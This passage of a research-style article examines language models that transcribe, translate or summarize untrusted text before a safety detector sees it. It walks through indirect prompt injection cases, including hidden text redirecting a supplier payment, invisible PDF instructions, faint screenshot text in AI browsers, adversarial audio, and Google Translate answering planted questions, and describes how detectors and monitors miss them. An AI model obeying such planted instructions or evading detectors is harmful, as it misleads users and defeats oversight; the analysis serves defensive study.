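# Language models that rewrite untrusted text before a safety detector reads it

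## How a rewriting model comes between untrusted text and its detector

Many systems that take in untrusted text pass it through a language model before any safety check runs. The model transcribes a scanned page, translates a foreign-language post into English, or shortens a web page to a paragraph, and the check then runs on the model's output. This design is useful because a text classifier can't read a photograph of a page, and classifiers for English are more mature than those for most other languages. But the check never runs on the original text, and the model does not always preserve its content.

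The *upstream model* rewrites the text. A *downstream model* reads the rewritten text and answers a question or takes an action based on it. A *detector* is a classifier, or a general model prompted to act as one, that flags harmful content or planted instructions. Planted instructions are harder to handle because they are addressed to the upstream model itself. For example, a translation model should translate a Turkish sentence that orders it to do something else, just as it would translate a threat in Turkish, but it may follow the order instead.

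### Why a model takes text for orders

A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the untrusted document all go into the same sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which specify in advance which part of a request is data, so that the database never runs it as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate data from instructions because, as David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

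*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes the same weakness in older telephone networks. They carried commands and voices on the same channel, so people could operate the network's controls by whistling into a handset. Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, put a stop to this by sending commands and voices through separate channels.

Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that label it as the user's words, a tool's output, or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activations reflect those labels. They trained probes, small classifiers that read the activations, on identical passages in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. In an ordinary conversation about gardening, text in the style of the model's private reasoning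 scored an average of 85% as "reasoning" under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. The tags had little effect on the score compared with the style. The same measure predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the planted text scored lowest as the user's words to 70% when it scored highest.

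*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice, but not as a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible wherever instructions and data share one internal space and nothing enforces their separation. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed, however, and the rates for well-defended models are low. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. An upstream model is often much smaller and cheaper, so its rate may well be worse.

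### Indirect prompt injection and what a detector looks for

An *embedded instruction* is text that someone places in untrusted content to make a model do what its user did not ask for. Placing it there is called *indirect prompt injection*. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that the attacker could be anyone whose text a chatbot might retrieve, whereas most people had pictured the attacker as the person typing to the chatbot. In one example, invisible instructions on a web page steered the Bing chatbot in Microsoft's browser when it read the page. They also warned that models were becoming an easily manipulated layer between people and the information they ask for, and that a manipulated summary could hide or invent facts.

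In an invented example, a packaging supplier emails a customer's accounts department. The visible message says that a delivery will be two days late and asks for payment of invoice 2041 to the usual account, ending 1182. Someone who broke into the supplier's mailbox has added a line under the signature, in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to give the account as one ending 7730 and not to mention the change. The clerk who opens the email sees only the visible message, but a model that reads the email's underlying text also gets the hidden line.

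Detectors come in two broad kinds. A moderation classifier scores text for toxicity, threats and the like, and would not flag the supplier's email, even with its hidden line. A detector for embedded instructions looks for text meant to command a model. Neither kind catches everything, even when it reads the original text. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adds that a detector trained to separate clean inputs from injected ones may pick up attack wording without showing whether the attack controls the model's response.

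*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) states the general rule that a defence at one component cannot detect an attack routed through another. If an instruction hidden in the untrusted text has already influenced the rewriting model, a detector that runs afterwards can only assess the rewritten text.

### Who reads the original

When a user uploads a photograph of a page, an upstream model can transcribe it and pass the transcript to the moderation classifier. The classifier then judges a text that people who open the upload never read, since they see only the photograph. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) points out that text-recognition systems may hand such text to a language model without enforced provenance, a record of which source each piece came from. Digital documents can also contain words that no person sees. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*,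 Wang (2026) put instructions into PDF files in tiny white type, and the text-extraction software still picked them up.

A foreign-language post takes a similar route. The upstream model translates the post from, say, Spanish into English, and an English classifier scores the translation, while the site's other users still read the Spanish. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta's FAIR laboratory, compared such pipelines with classifiers working in the original language, across 17 languages. Where no classifier trained on closely similar data was available, the best pairing of translator and English classifier beat the best original-language classifier in 13 of 16 languages. That is a strong result for ordinary toxic posts, but the paper did not test posts written to manipulate the translator. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*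 (2026) warns that translation systems can themselves introduce or obscure toxic content, so translating first is a design choice and not a "neutral preprocessing step".

Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, fetches a web page. The agent supplies an address and a prompt specifying what to extract. A small, fast model runs that prompt on the page, and for most fetches the agent receives that model's answer instead of the page. In those cases, only the small model reads the original unless the user opens it, and a detector that inspects only what the agent receives also reads just the answer.

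Anthropic lists this separation among its safeguards because it keeps possibly malicious text out of the main agent's context. But in its account of containment, Anthropic also warns that a system may trust a helper model's output more than a raw web page because the output came from "us", which gives attackers a new way in. Much the same thing happens within a single agent during compaction, when a model-written summary replaces the agent's long history.

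### What can become of the supplier's email

Suppose the customer runs the email through a chain of this last kind. An upstream model summarizes the email, and a detector scans the summary for embedded instructions. The clerk then reads the summary, and a payments agent with permission to edit supplier records acts on it. The hidden line can lead to six outcomes.

| Outcome | What the upstream model writes | What the detector gets | Who is at risk |
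|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed: the model acts on the instruction, so its output is already the attacker's | "Delivery two days late. Pay invoice 2041 to the account ending 7730." | An ordinary payment line with no instruction to an AI in it | The clerk and the payments agent |
| Dropped: the instruction is missing and nothing says that it existed | "Delivery two days late. Pay invoice 2041 to the usual account, ending 1182." | Clean text | Nobody, this time |
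| Reworded: the instruction survives in other words and can still steer a later model | "Delivery two days late. The supplier would like its account on file updated to the one ending 7730." | A polite business request | The payments agent above all, and a hurried clerk |
| Neutralized: the output reports the instruction in a form that no longer commands | "Delivery two days late. The email also contains hidden text that tries to make AI assistants change the bank account." | A description of the attack | Nobody, unless the payments agent misreads the description |
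| Carried through: the instruction arrives unchanged | The summary, with the hidden line copied word for word | The attacker's own wording | The payments agent, if the detector misses it |
| Refused: the model declines the task | "I can't help with this message." | A refusal and none of the email | Nobody is misled, but the clerk never hears about the invoice |

The categories in the table are not always easy to tell apart. "Obeyed" and "reworded" both put the attacker's account number in the summary, but they present it differently. If the model obeyed, the summary states the new account number as fact. If it reworded the instruction, the summary says the supplier asked for the change. A careful clerk might then call the supplier to check, but a payments agent might simply make the change. One output can also fit two categories, for instance if the model switches the account number but ignores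 the order to keep quiet about it.

What counts as obeying also depends on the task. A translation model obeys when it carries out a request in the text instead of translating it, as Google Translate did when it answered questions people had given it to translate.

Refusing to rewrite a text is the cautious outcome for the payments agent, but it leaves the detector without the text it needs to check. *Translate, then Detect* found that safety-tuned language models sometimes refuse to translate toxic posts, which can severely limit what the toxicity classifier covers. Unless the pipeline catches these refusals, the classifier will score a polite apology instead of the toxic post. Extra training on translation lowered the refusal rate, though it could also make toxicity detection less accurate for languages with little data.

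Gupta and Tembey count an attack as successful only if the model's response materially follows the planted instruction. Quoting, describing, translating, warning about or refusing the instruction does not count. This is the right rule for a model that works alone, but it is too lenient for an upstream model in a chain, because a faithful quotation passes the attacker's words to another model that may have more power to act on them.

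### Safe for the reader, lost to the detector

The upstream model's output therefore has to be judged separately on whether it is safe for the next reader and whether it still gives the detector evidence that an attack took place. Dropping the hidden line protects the clerk and the payments agent but destroys the evidence. Copying it through keeps the evidence but leaves the payments agent exposed. Neutralizing the line does well at both protecting readers and preserving evidence, while obeying it does neither.

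Evidence of failed attacks is useful because attackers try again. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including a model's full input and output, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, and the failed attempts can reveal its early stages. In the Claude Opus 4.7 figures, an attack almost never works on a single attempt, but an attacker who can adapt and try a hundred times has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding at least once. If the upstream model drops the early attempts and nothing records them, the operator loses that warning. The attack is also hard to detect afterward, since Anthropic observes that once a poisoned input has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized call.

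A tool that is good at detecting attempted injections can be rather poor at detecting successful ones. Gupta and Tembey adapted five methods that read a model's internal activity and tested them on 2,000 attacks per model against 1,000 harmless inputs. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless input, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a probe trained to detect the presence of an injection scored 0.898 on attacks that failed but only 0.637 on attacks that worked. A method that tracks how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.691 on failed attacks and 0.949 on successful ones. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a detector reading finished summaries lacks.

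The lost evidence is hard to recover because usually no error, flag or log entry marks the change. If the model drops a hidden line from an email, the summary reads just like the summary of an email that never had one. A good final result doesn't show where the instruction was stopped either, since, as Wang notes, the summarizer may have removed it, or a second agent may have received it and declined to act. Error messages can also arrive unlabeled. According to Anthropic, in versions of Claude Code before 2.1.212, the error text from an overloaded service could reach the agent as if it were the content of the page.

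Rewriting models can silently drop qualifiers even without an attacker. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave ordinary summarizers and memory-compressing models notes that called an action authorized but labeled that claim unverified. The summarizers dropped the label in 10–13% of outputs and the memory compressors in 36–90%, depending on the model. Hu then passed 40 risky requests through a summarizer and a compressor before a safety monitor approved or refused them. Three monitors approved at most 5% of the requests when the label was intact, but 57–81% after the rewriting. Using a summarizer that nearly always kept the wording lowered approval only to 43–48%.

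When the mark was present, the monitors also refused about half or more of the harmless requests. The models were small and open, and they handled claims of permission rather than embedded instructions. Still, the monitors changed their answers because words were lost before the text reached them, and nothing in that text showed the loss.

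## When a model transcribes images, documents or speech

When models transcribe, they sometimes correct what they read or copy out text that a person looking at the page can't see, even though they are supposed to change nothing.

### Reading characters and predicting text

Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) software, such as the open-source program Tesseract, matches the shapes on a page to characters, so it should transcribe the misspelling "paymnet" as "paymnet". A vision-language model combines an image encoder with a language model, which writes the transcript token by token. It chooses each token based on both the image and what usually comes next in text. On a clean page these agree, and such models often match or beat traditional OCR software. When the page has "paymnet", they conflict, and the model may write "payment" instead.

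Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured how often this happens. Their test set, FaithC4, has 1,455 single-page documents made from web text: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters on each page by shuffling letters within words or by replacing letters with random or similar-looking ones. They didn't use shuffling on the Chinese pages because Chinese has no spaces between words. They rendered the altered text as sharp page images and scored each system against that text, so correcting it counted as an error.

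They ran 15 systems on these pages: eight general-purpose vision-language models, five specialized for OCR, and two traditional programs, Tesseract and docTR. They asked the general-purpose models to extract all the text, without warning them about odd spellings.

The main measure was word error rate, which compares a transcript with the correct text:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of words the system replaced, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words in the correct text. If the correct text has ten words and the transcript changes one and omits another, the word error rate is 2/10, or 20%. For Chinese, Lee and colleagues counted characters instead of words.

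On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of the two traditional programs by at most 0.72 percentage points. The increase for the OCR-specialized models was 0.10 to 3.42 points, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. For most general-purpose models, it was 0.59 to 3.44 points. InternVL3.5-4B had the largest increase, at 6.90 points, while Gemini-3-Flash's error rate rose by at most 0.23 points.

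Lee and colleagues conclude that the same ranking holds in all three languages, but their figures support this much less strongly outside English. Tesseract lost 3.59 points on Korean pages with random letters, more than any other system, and it already got 40% of Korean words wrong on clean pages. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B read the altered pages no worse than the clean ones.

### How often a model restores a scrambled word

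A model may make more errors because it is correcting the spelling or because it is misreading the text, so Lee and colleagues sorted the wrong words by what the system had written instead. The table gives their English results for shuffled letters. The fourth column is the second multiplied by the third.

| System | Scrambled words it got wrong | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Restored, out of all scrambled words | Errors on other words: clean page, then altered page |
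|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.69% | 0% | 0% | 0.40%, 0.57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (general) | 0.60% | 0% | 0% | 0.35%, 0.41% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (general) | 3.00% | 27.35% | about 0.8% | 0.35%, 2.18% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (general) | 3.95% | 31.33% | about 1.2% | 0.40%, 2.93% |
| olmOCR-2-7B (OCR-specialized) | 4.81% | 58.63% | about 2.8% | 0.42%, 3.76% |
| InternVL3.5-4B (general) | 10.40% | 46.37% | about 4.8% | 1.34%, 7.89% |

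The third and fourth columns are easy to confuse. Of the scrambled words that olmOCR-2-7B got wrong, it restored 58.63%, but the paper's prose treats that figure as a share of all scrambled words. Out of every hundred scrambled words, olmOCR-2-7B copied about 95 correctly and restored about three. The traditional programs and Gemini-3-Flash restored none.

The last column, perhaps more worrying for anyone who relies on the transcript, shows that scrambling a few words made some models misread unaltered words too. olmOCR-2-7B misread them at up to nine times its rate on clean pages. Accuracy on clean pages didn't predict this effect, since Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini-3-Flash made equally few errors on them, but only Qwen3.5-4B got much worse. A small word error rate can also include a serious mistake. On a page of 600 words, one wrong account number adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the rate.

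To see where restoration comes from, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and prompted Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of those with look-alike letters, but none of those with random letters, which leave no recognizable word to restore. It restored 8–10% of scrambled words of four to six letters, but none of eight or more. Its attention was also higher on the altered words than on the originals, so it had not simply overlooked the change.

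Telling the models to copy everything exactly and correct nothing helped somewhat. With this instruction, scrambling raised the word error rate by 1.07 points instead of 2.04 for Qwen3-VL-4B, and by 1.04 instead of 1.48 for Qwen3.5-4B. But both models made slightly more errors on clean pages.

None of these pages contained an embedded instruction, so applying the results to attacks is an inference. Suppose an attacker misspells a command to get it past a filter that looks for known phrases. Traditional OCR would pass on the misspelling. A vision-language model might restore some of the words, which would help a detector that reads the transcript but might also give a downstream model a plain command instead of a garbled one. Many English command verbs are short, which puts them in the length range where Qwen3-VL-4B restored most.

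The help to the detector is probably the larger effect. A model that restores each garbled word a few percent of the time would seldom restore a whole sentence. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models recovered scrambled words about as well as people do, so a capable downstream model may understand the garbled command anyway. But restoration also removes the odd spelling that might have shown a human reviewer that somebody was disguising something.

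### Obeying a page instead of copying it

A vision-language model can also follow instructions written on the page it reads. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, planted commands in documents and gave each document to six models, both as text and as page images. The commands were to add a marker after the answer, put the answer in a certain format, or replace it with a fixed phrase.

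In one test on 90 of the documents, three of the models had to copy out the planted passage word for word without acting on it. When the documents came as text, Qwen3-VL-8B copied only one of the 90 replacement commands and obeyed the other 89. From page images, it copied 76% of the replacement commands. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied more than 90% of each kind of command from images, while GPT-5-nano copied only 37–54%. The image figures don't separate obeying from misreading, so they don't show how often a model obeyed a command in an image instead of transcribing it. All six models in the study were general-purpose, and OCR-specialized models may behave differently.

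When a model does transcribe a command, it passes the command on to the next reader. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) found that when models were asked to extract any text from photographs with instructions overlaid on them, most returned the instruction more than 80% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also tested how transcription affects whether a model follows planted commands. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B 89 documents containing marker and formatting commands, as page images, OCR transcripts of those images, or the original text. The model carried out the command in 1.11% of cases from the image, 41.80% from the transcript and 70.96% from the original text. Correcting the OCR errors in the planted command raised the transcript rate by only about three points, too little to distinguish from chance. These results are much more direct evidence than anything in FaithC4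 that transcription can make a planted command more effective against a downstream model.

The likely reason is that models learn to follow instructions almost entirely from text. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, gave six models pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to answer in French and in German, with one instruction typed and the other in an image. Each model could follow either instruction when it came alone. When the two conflicted, the models followed the typed one more often, from 2 times as often for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 times for Kimi-K2.6. Zhang and colleagues propose turning untrusted text into pictures as a defence. An OCR step in front of a text model instead turns instructions in pictures into text, the form these models followed more often.

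However, models can also obey commands written in images. In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed 78% of the replacement commands in page images, while none of the other five models obeyed more than about 1%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which hardly ever replaced its answer, still obeyed about half of the marker commands and 60% of the formatting commands. Better instruction-following may make the problem worse. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), every model tested could read a command written across a photograph of a tiger, but only the larger ones obeyed it instead of describing the tiger.

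### Text in the file that is missing from the page

With a scanned page, the upstream model and a human reader start from the same image, but a PDF can give them different text. A PDF contains both instructions for drawing the page and text that software can extract without drawing it, and the two don't have to match.

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical in print, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The second version's extractable text also contained a sixth problem (a simple quadratic equation) and several notes addressed to AI solvers. Howard gave each file to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete answer sheet.

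Both assistants obeyed the hidden problem and reported it in the same output: they solved the invisible sixth problem and mentioned that it was missing from the printed quiz. They did not comply with the odder requests, which included one for a cryptographic signature and one for the assistant's identity. Codex wrote that it was treating notes aimed at AI as content, not instructions, but then solved the extra problem.

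Howard ran each condition only once per assistant and could not see how either one processed the PDF, so the experiment gives no failure rate. It does show why looking for attack wording may not be enough. The request to solve an equation was ordinary for an algebra quiz and was suspicious only because it was invisible.

Whether hidden text reaches the transcript depends on how the tool reads the file. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, put white text and tiny text into a paper's PDF and tried several tools. The extraction library PyMuPDF returned both, and ChatGPT could read both. Mistral OCR returned both when it received the PDF itself, but neither when it received an image of the page. Google's Gemini service also missed both, which suggests that it too worked from an image.

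Keuper had ten models review 1,000 conference submissions, with a short note planted before each paper's text. A note with instructions to give high scores raised GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate from 54% to 100%, and one with instructions to give low scores cut it to zero. Three of the models hardly reacted to either note, but they also often failed to produce valid scores, so they may have resisted only because they follow instructions poorly.

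Text can be hidden without a special colour or size. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no visible shape. Text extraction returns these characters, but they don't appear in an image of the page. A font can also display a different letter from the one stored in the file. Phishing emails use similar methods to hide text from their readers.

Once a tool has extracted a document's text, a detector that reads only that text can't tell which words were visible. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) is a benchmark for this problem, made up of 29,322 generated PDFs. About a third contain hidden instructions, such as text placed off the page or drawn in an invisible mode. PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for prompt injection, caught only 25.2% of the attacks in the test files when given the extracted text. A detector that also used the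 PDF's structure, such as text positions and drawing modes, missed 2 of 973 attacks and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files.

That comparison favors the second detector because it had trained on files from the same generator, whereas PromptGuard came ready-made. The better of two models that used only structural features reached an F1 score of 0.651, against 0.960 for the combined detector. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) A text-only model trained on the benchmark scored perfectly, partly because it learned marker phrases that the generator had left in the files. So it is hard to tell how much of the combined detector's lead comes from using the structure and how much from familiarity with the generator. All the files were synthetic single pages, and nobody had adapted the attacks to get past the detector.

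Despite these limits, a transcript made from the page image drops most hidden text, while extracted text includes the hidden words but doesn't show that they were hidden. A system that produces both can compare them. PhantomLint, an earlier detector that Thienpreecha and Subramanian describe, checks for this mismatch between what a person sees and what a model receives.

### Screenshots in AI browsers

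Converting a page to an image removes text that exactly matches the background colour, but text in a nearly matching colour remains in the pixels. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, two employees of the browser company Brave, described an attack that uses such text in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. They demonstrated it on Comet, a competing AI browser from Perplexity that lets users take a screenshot of a website and ask questions about it. They put instructions on a web page in faint blue on yellow, which a person would hardly notice. When the user took a screenshot, Comet recognized the text and passed it to the language model without separating it from the user's question. The model then treated it as a command and could use the browser's tools to carry it out.

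Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on October 1 and published it on October 21. The post gives no success rate. Because Comet's code is not public, Chaikin and Sahib could not tell whether a separate OCR program or the model itself had read the image. If a separate program read it, the case closely resembles the transcript experiment by Liu and colleagues. The text was originally part of a picture, but looked like something the user had typed by the time it reached the model.

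A filter that checks only the web page's visible text, or only what the user types, would miss text that arrives this way. Attackers don't always need to hide the text, though. The same post reports that Fellou, another AI browser, somewhat resisted hidden instructions but trusted a page's visible text. Asking it to open a website was enough to send that text to its model.

### Speech, transcripts and moderators

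Many voice systems are cascades, in which a speech recognizer transcribes the audio and a text moderator then decides whether the transcript is harmful. If a caller speaks an instruction aimed at the AI system, a good recognizer will transcribe it, and the moderator has a fair chance of catching it.

However, the moderator gets only the words. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, note that whispering, stress in the voice and traces of synthetic speech all disappear from the transcript. A scam call can depend heavily on an urgent, commanding tone, but its words may look routine when transcribed. The moderator also receives any recognition errors. Ranjan and colleagues put the typical word error rate on noisy speech at 8–12%, and give the example of a recognizer that transcribes a request to transfer 1,000 as a request for 100.

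The paper describes a classifier that judges the sound directly while a recognizer produces the transcript alongside it. It classified 99.16% of 947 test clips correctly and missed 7 of the 300 harmful ones, four of them because of background noise. The recordings were in English and made by voice actors in a studio, conditions very different from a bad phone line. The losses the paper describes are plausible, but it didn't test a conventional cascade on the same clips, so the result doesn't show how many attacks a text-only moderator misses for lack of tone.

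Attackers can also target the recognizer with sounds that contain no words. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a short fixed sound that made the speech model Qwen2-Audio output nothing when placed before a recording. It worked on nearly every recording in the main English test set and on at least 96% of those in three others. Against a second model, Granite-Speech, the success rate fell from 98.5% to 46.0% when the model used a more thorough method of choosing its output. Earlier work had silenced Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recognizer, in the same way.

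An empty transcript gives a moderator nothing to flag, and Ma and colleagues note that this could get harmful speech past a platform's moderation. A system could treat an empty transcript of an audible recording as a warning sign, but the researchers also made a selective version of the attack that would be harder to spot. One sound produced empty transcripts for 92.2% of recordings of women but only 14.7% of recordings of men, so much of the traffic would still look normal.

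Other sounds changed the model's task. When Ma and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, one such sound made it transcribe the speech in English instead, about as accurately as if they had asked for a transcript. An English-language moderator would work well on that output, but the attack shows that a sound can override the operator's typed instructions. Ma and colleagues needed access to the model's weights to find these sounds, and they did not test them on models whose weights are secret.

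Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, made background noise that caused Qwen2-Audio to output a phrase of their choice, such as an order to delete calendar events. The attack succeeded in every run, and they adapted the method for noise played through a loudspeaker. If a recognizer in a cascade produced such a transcript, the text moderator could catch the order, even though nobody had spoken it. They also designed noise to make transcription less accurate in general. At the quieter setting, this noise raised the word error rate to 28%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar loudness, so random noise caused much of the same damage.

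Newer voice assistants often replace the cascade with an end-to-end model, which takes in sound directly. Developers made this change because a cascade is slow and loses acoustic detail, according to *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers altered recordings in ways that listeners would hardly notice and tested them on 13 end-to-end models. The attacker could change only the recording and did not know what the user would ask about it. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour, including refusing the user's request and misusing tools. Commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure also carried out unauthorized actions, such as sending user information by email.

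These attacks, too, required access to the weights of the target model or a closely related one, but many companies publish the weights of such models. An end-to-end model also doesn't have to transcribe the speech it receives. Unless the operator adds a separate speech recognizer, a text moderator can check only the model's reply, and the model may already have sent the email by then.

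## When a translation model comes before the classifier

Unlike a transcript, which should keep the original words, a translation replaces nearly all of them. An English classifier that reads only the translation can't detect whether the translation model followed instructions in the post, refused to translate it or toned it down. Translating first can still be the better choice, because classifiers that read the original text perform worse in many languages.

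### Understanding an order and carrying it out

To translate a sentence, a model has to work out what it means. With "Book a table for two", it must recognize a request for a reservation before it can choose the right French verb. By the time it starts writing, it has already interpreted the request and can either translate it or respond to it. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes translation models' vulnerability to prompt injection to this, since "semantic understanding is prerequisite to translation".

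A translation model can understand an instruction without following it. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, needed to translate several hundred questions for an experiment. They chose mBART-50, a model tuned specifically for translation, because it doesn't tend to answer questions. An operator gets a general-purpose language model to translate by putting a request in front of the post, so the model can switch tasks if the post contains a competing request.

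Sun and Miceli-Barone tested whether models asked to translate a question would follow an instruction to answer it instead. They took 817 factual questions in English, German, French, Romanian and Russian, and put a sentence with that instruction before each one. They ran the questions through six families of models, including GPT-3 and Llama 2, and counted an output as a translation if it ended in a question mark.

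They used this crude test because BLEU, the standard measure, failed. BLEU scores a translation by how many word sequences it shares with a reference translation. In one case, a good translation of a question scored 23, while an answer to the same question scored 39 because it repeated more of the question's wording. An operator who monitors a translator with BLEU could easily miss this kind of attack.

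Under attack, an average of 63% of the models' German-to-English outputs still ended in a question mark, compared with 49% of their English-to-German outputs. The other languages showed the same gap, even without an attack. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question distracts a model more when it is in the language the model knows best. Larger models also sometimes did worse. When GPT-3 models translated from English into German or French, accuracy peaked at a middle size and then fell sharply, although two later models as large as the biggest GPT-3 reversed the trend.

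### The WMT 2024 test suite

The same researchers then tried more attacks on more systems. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, tested the systems in that year's WMT shared task, a competition for machine translation. Each system had to translate the questions as they stood and in five attack formats:

- The direct attack put an instruction to answer in front of the question.
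- The task switch began with a sentence and its finished translation, as if the translator's job were already over, and then asked for an answer.
- A longer task switch added an example of a question with its answer.
- The last two formats wrapped each task switch in JSON, a data format that the system might use internally.

GPT-4o-mini then classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table gives the share classified as answers, averaged over all language pairs.

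| Input | General-purpose models | Language models tuned for translation | Other competition entries | Commercial online systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 6% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Direct attack | 46% | 26% | 22% | 14% |
| Task switch | 39% | 31% | 30% | 32% |
| Task switch with an example | 36% | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Task switch in JSON | 13% | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| Task switch with an example, in JSON | 22% | 10% | 14% | 6% |

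The baseline rate in the first row is 6–7%, which may be partly due to the judge's own errors. Under the direct attack, the rates for general-purpose models were about 40 points higher, even though their prompts included four example translations. Tuning a language model for translation roughly halved that increase.

The commercial systems, which Miceli-Barone and Sun call strikingly robust, withstood the direct attack well, but under the plain task switch they answered 32% of the time, about as often as the tuned models. A vendor that had tested only the direct attack would have greatly overestimated its translator's robustness. The low figures for the other competition entries are also misleading, because those entries translated only 62% of the questions even without an attack, and under attack they often produced neither a translation nor an answer.

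The paper says that JSON completely confused the systems, so they output irrelevant text. The judge's figures don't really support this. Adding JSON to the task switch mostly weakened the attack. Across all system types, the share of translations rose from 41% to 62%, while the share of outputs that were neither translation nor answer barely changed, from 26% to 27%.

The language of the attack also mattered, but in no consistent direction. For the two pairs with Czech and Japanese sources, Miceli-Barone and Sun also wrote the attacks in English. Under the direct attack, the commercial systems answered 17 percentage points more often when the text was in English, while the general-purpose models did so 23 points less often.

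These results are two years old and are an imperfect guide to moderation. The models translated out of English, from Czech into Ukrainian, or from Japanese into Chinese, whereas a moderation pipeline normally translates into English. The earlier experiment suggests that translating into English is safer, but it used older models. It is also harmless for a translator to answer a trivia question instead of translating it. An attacker who wanted to hide a threat would need the translator to replace it with innocent text, and neither experiment tested that.

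### Google Translate after the move to Gemini

Google switched Translate to its Gemini models in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. By early February 2026, a Tumblr user called Argumate had found that Translate would sometimes answer questions. Argumate typed a question in Chinese and added an English instruction to answer it. Translate returned the question in English, with an answer in place of the instruction. A detector reading that output would have received the question and answer but not the instruction.

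The LessWrong post describes a repeat of the tests on February 7, in which all but one worked. When asked whether it thought it was conscious, Translate answered about half the time and translated normally otherwise. The attack worked from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English, but not from English into other languages. It also failed when the instruction was in French, German or Japanese, or when the author reworded it.

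This weakness is narrow compared with the 46% in the WMT tests, but the author tried variations by hand on a single day, and a more determined attacker might have found other wordings that worked. The Decoder reports that someone known as Pliny the Liberator used the same technique to get instructions for making drugs and malware. So the translator could produce harmful text that was nowhere in the original, and in a moderation pipeline that text would count against whoever wrote the post.

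Several readers of the LessWrong post could not reproduce the behaviour by February 10 or on a phone. One reader got an answer in a desktop browser, but when the browser identified itself as a phone, Translate returned the instruction as text. Google may have been running different translators for different visitors. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported on February 9 that only the new Advanced mode was affected and switching to Classic mode avoided the problem. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* reported the problem mostly with certain languages, such as Chinese.

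Google had not commented when Android Authority published its article. The LessWrong author considered reporting the problem to Google's bug bounty programme, but Google had said the programme didn't cover prompt injection. The author did not test document translation, website translation or the API. A moderation system would most likely use the API, so although the case shows that a major translation product obeyed embedded instructions, it doesn't show how often a moderation system would have failed.

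### How much translating first helps

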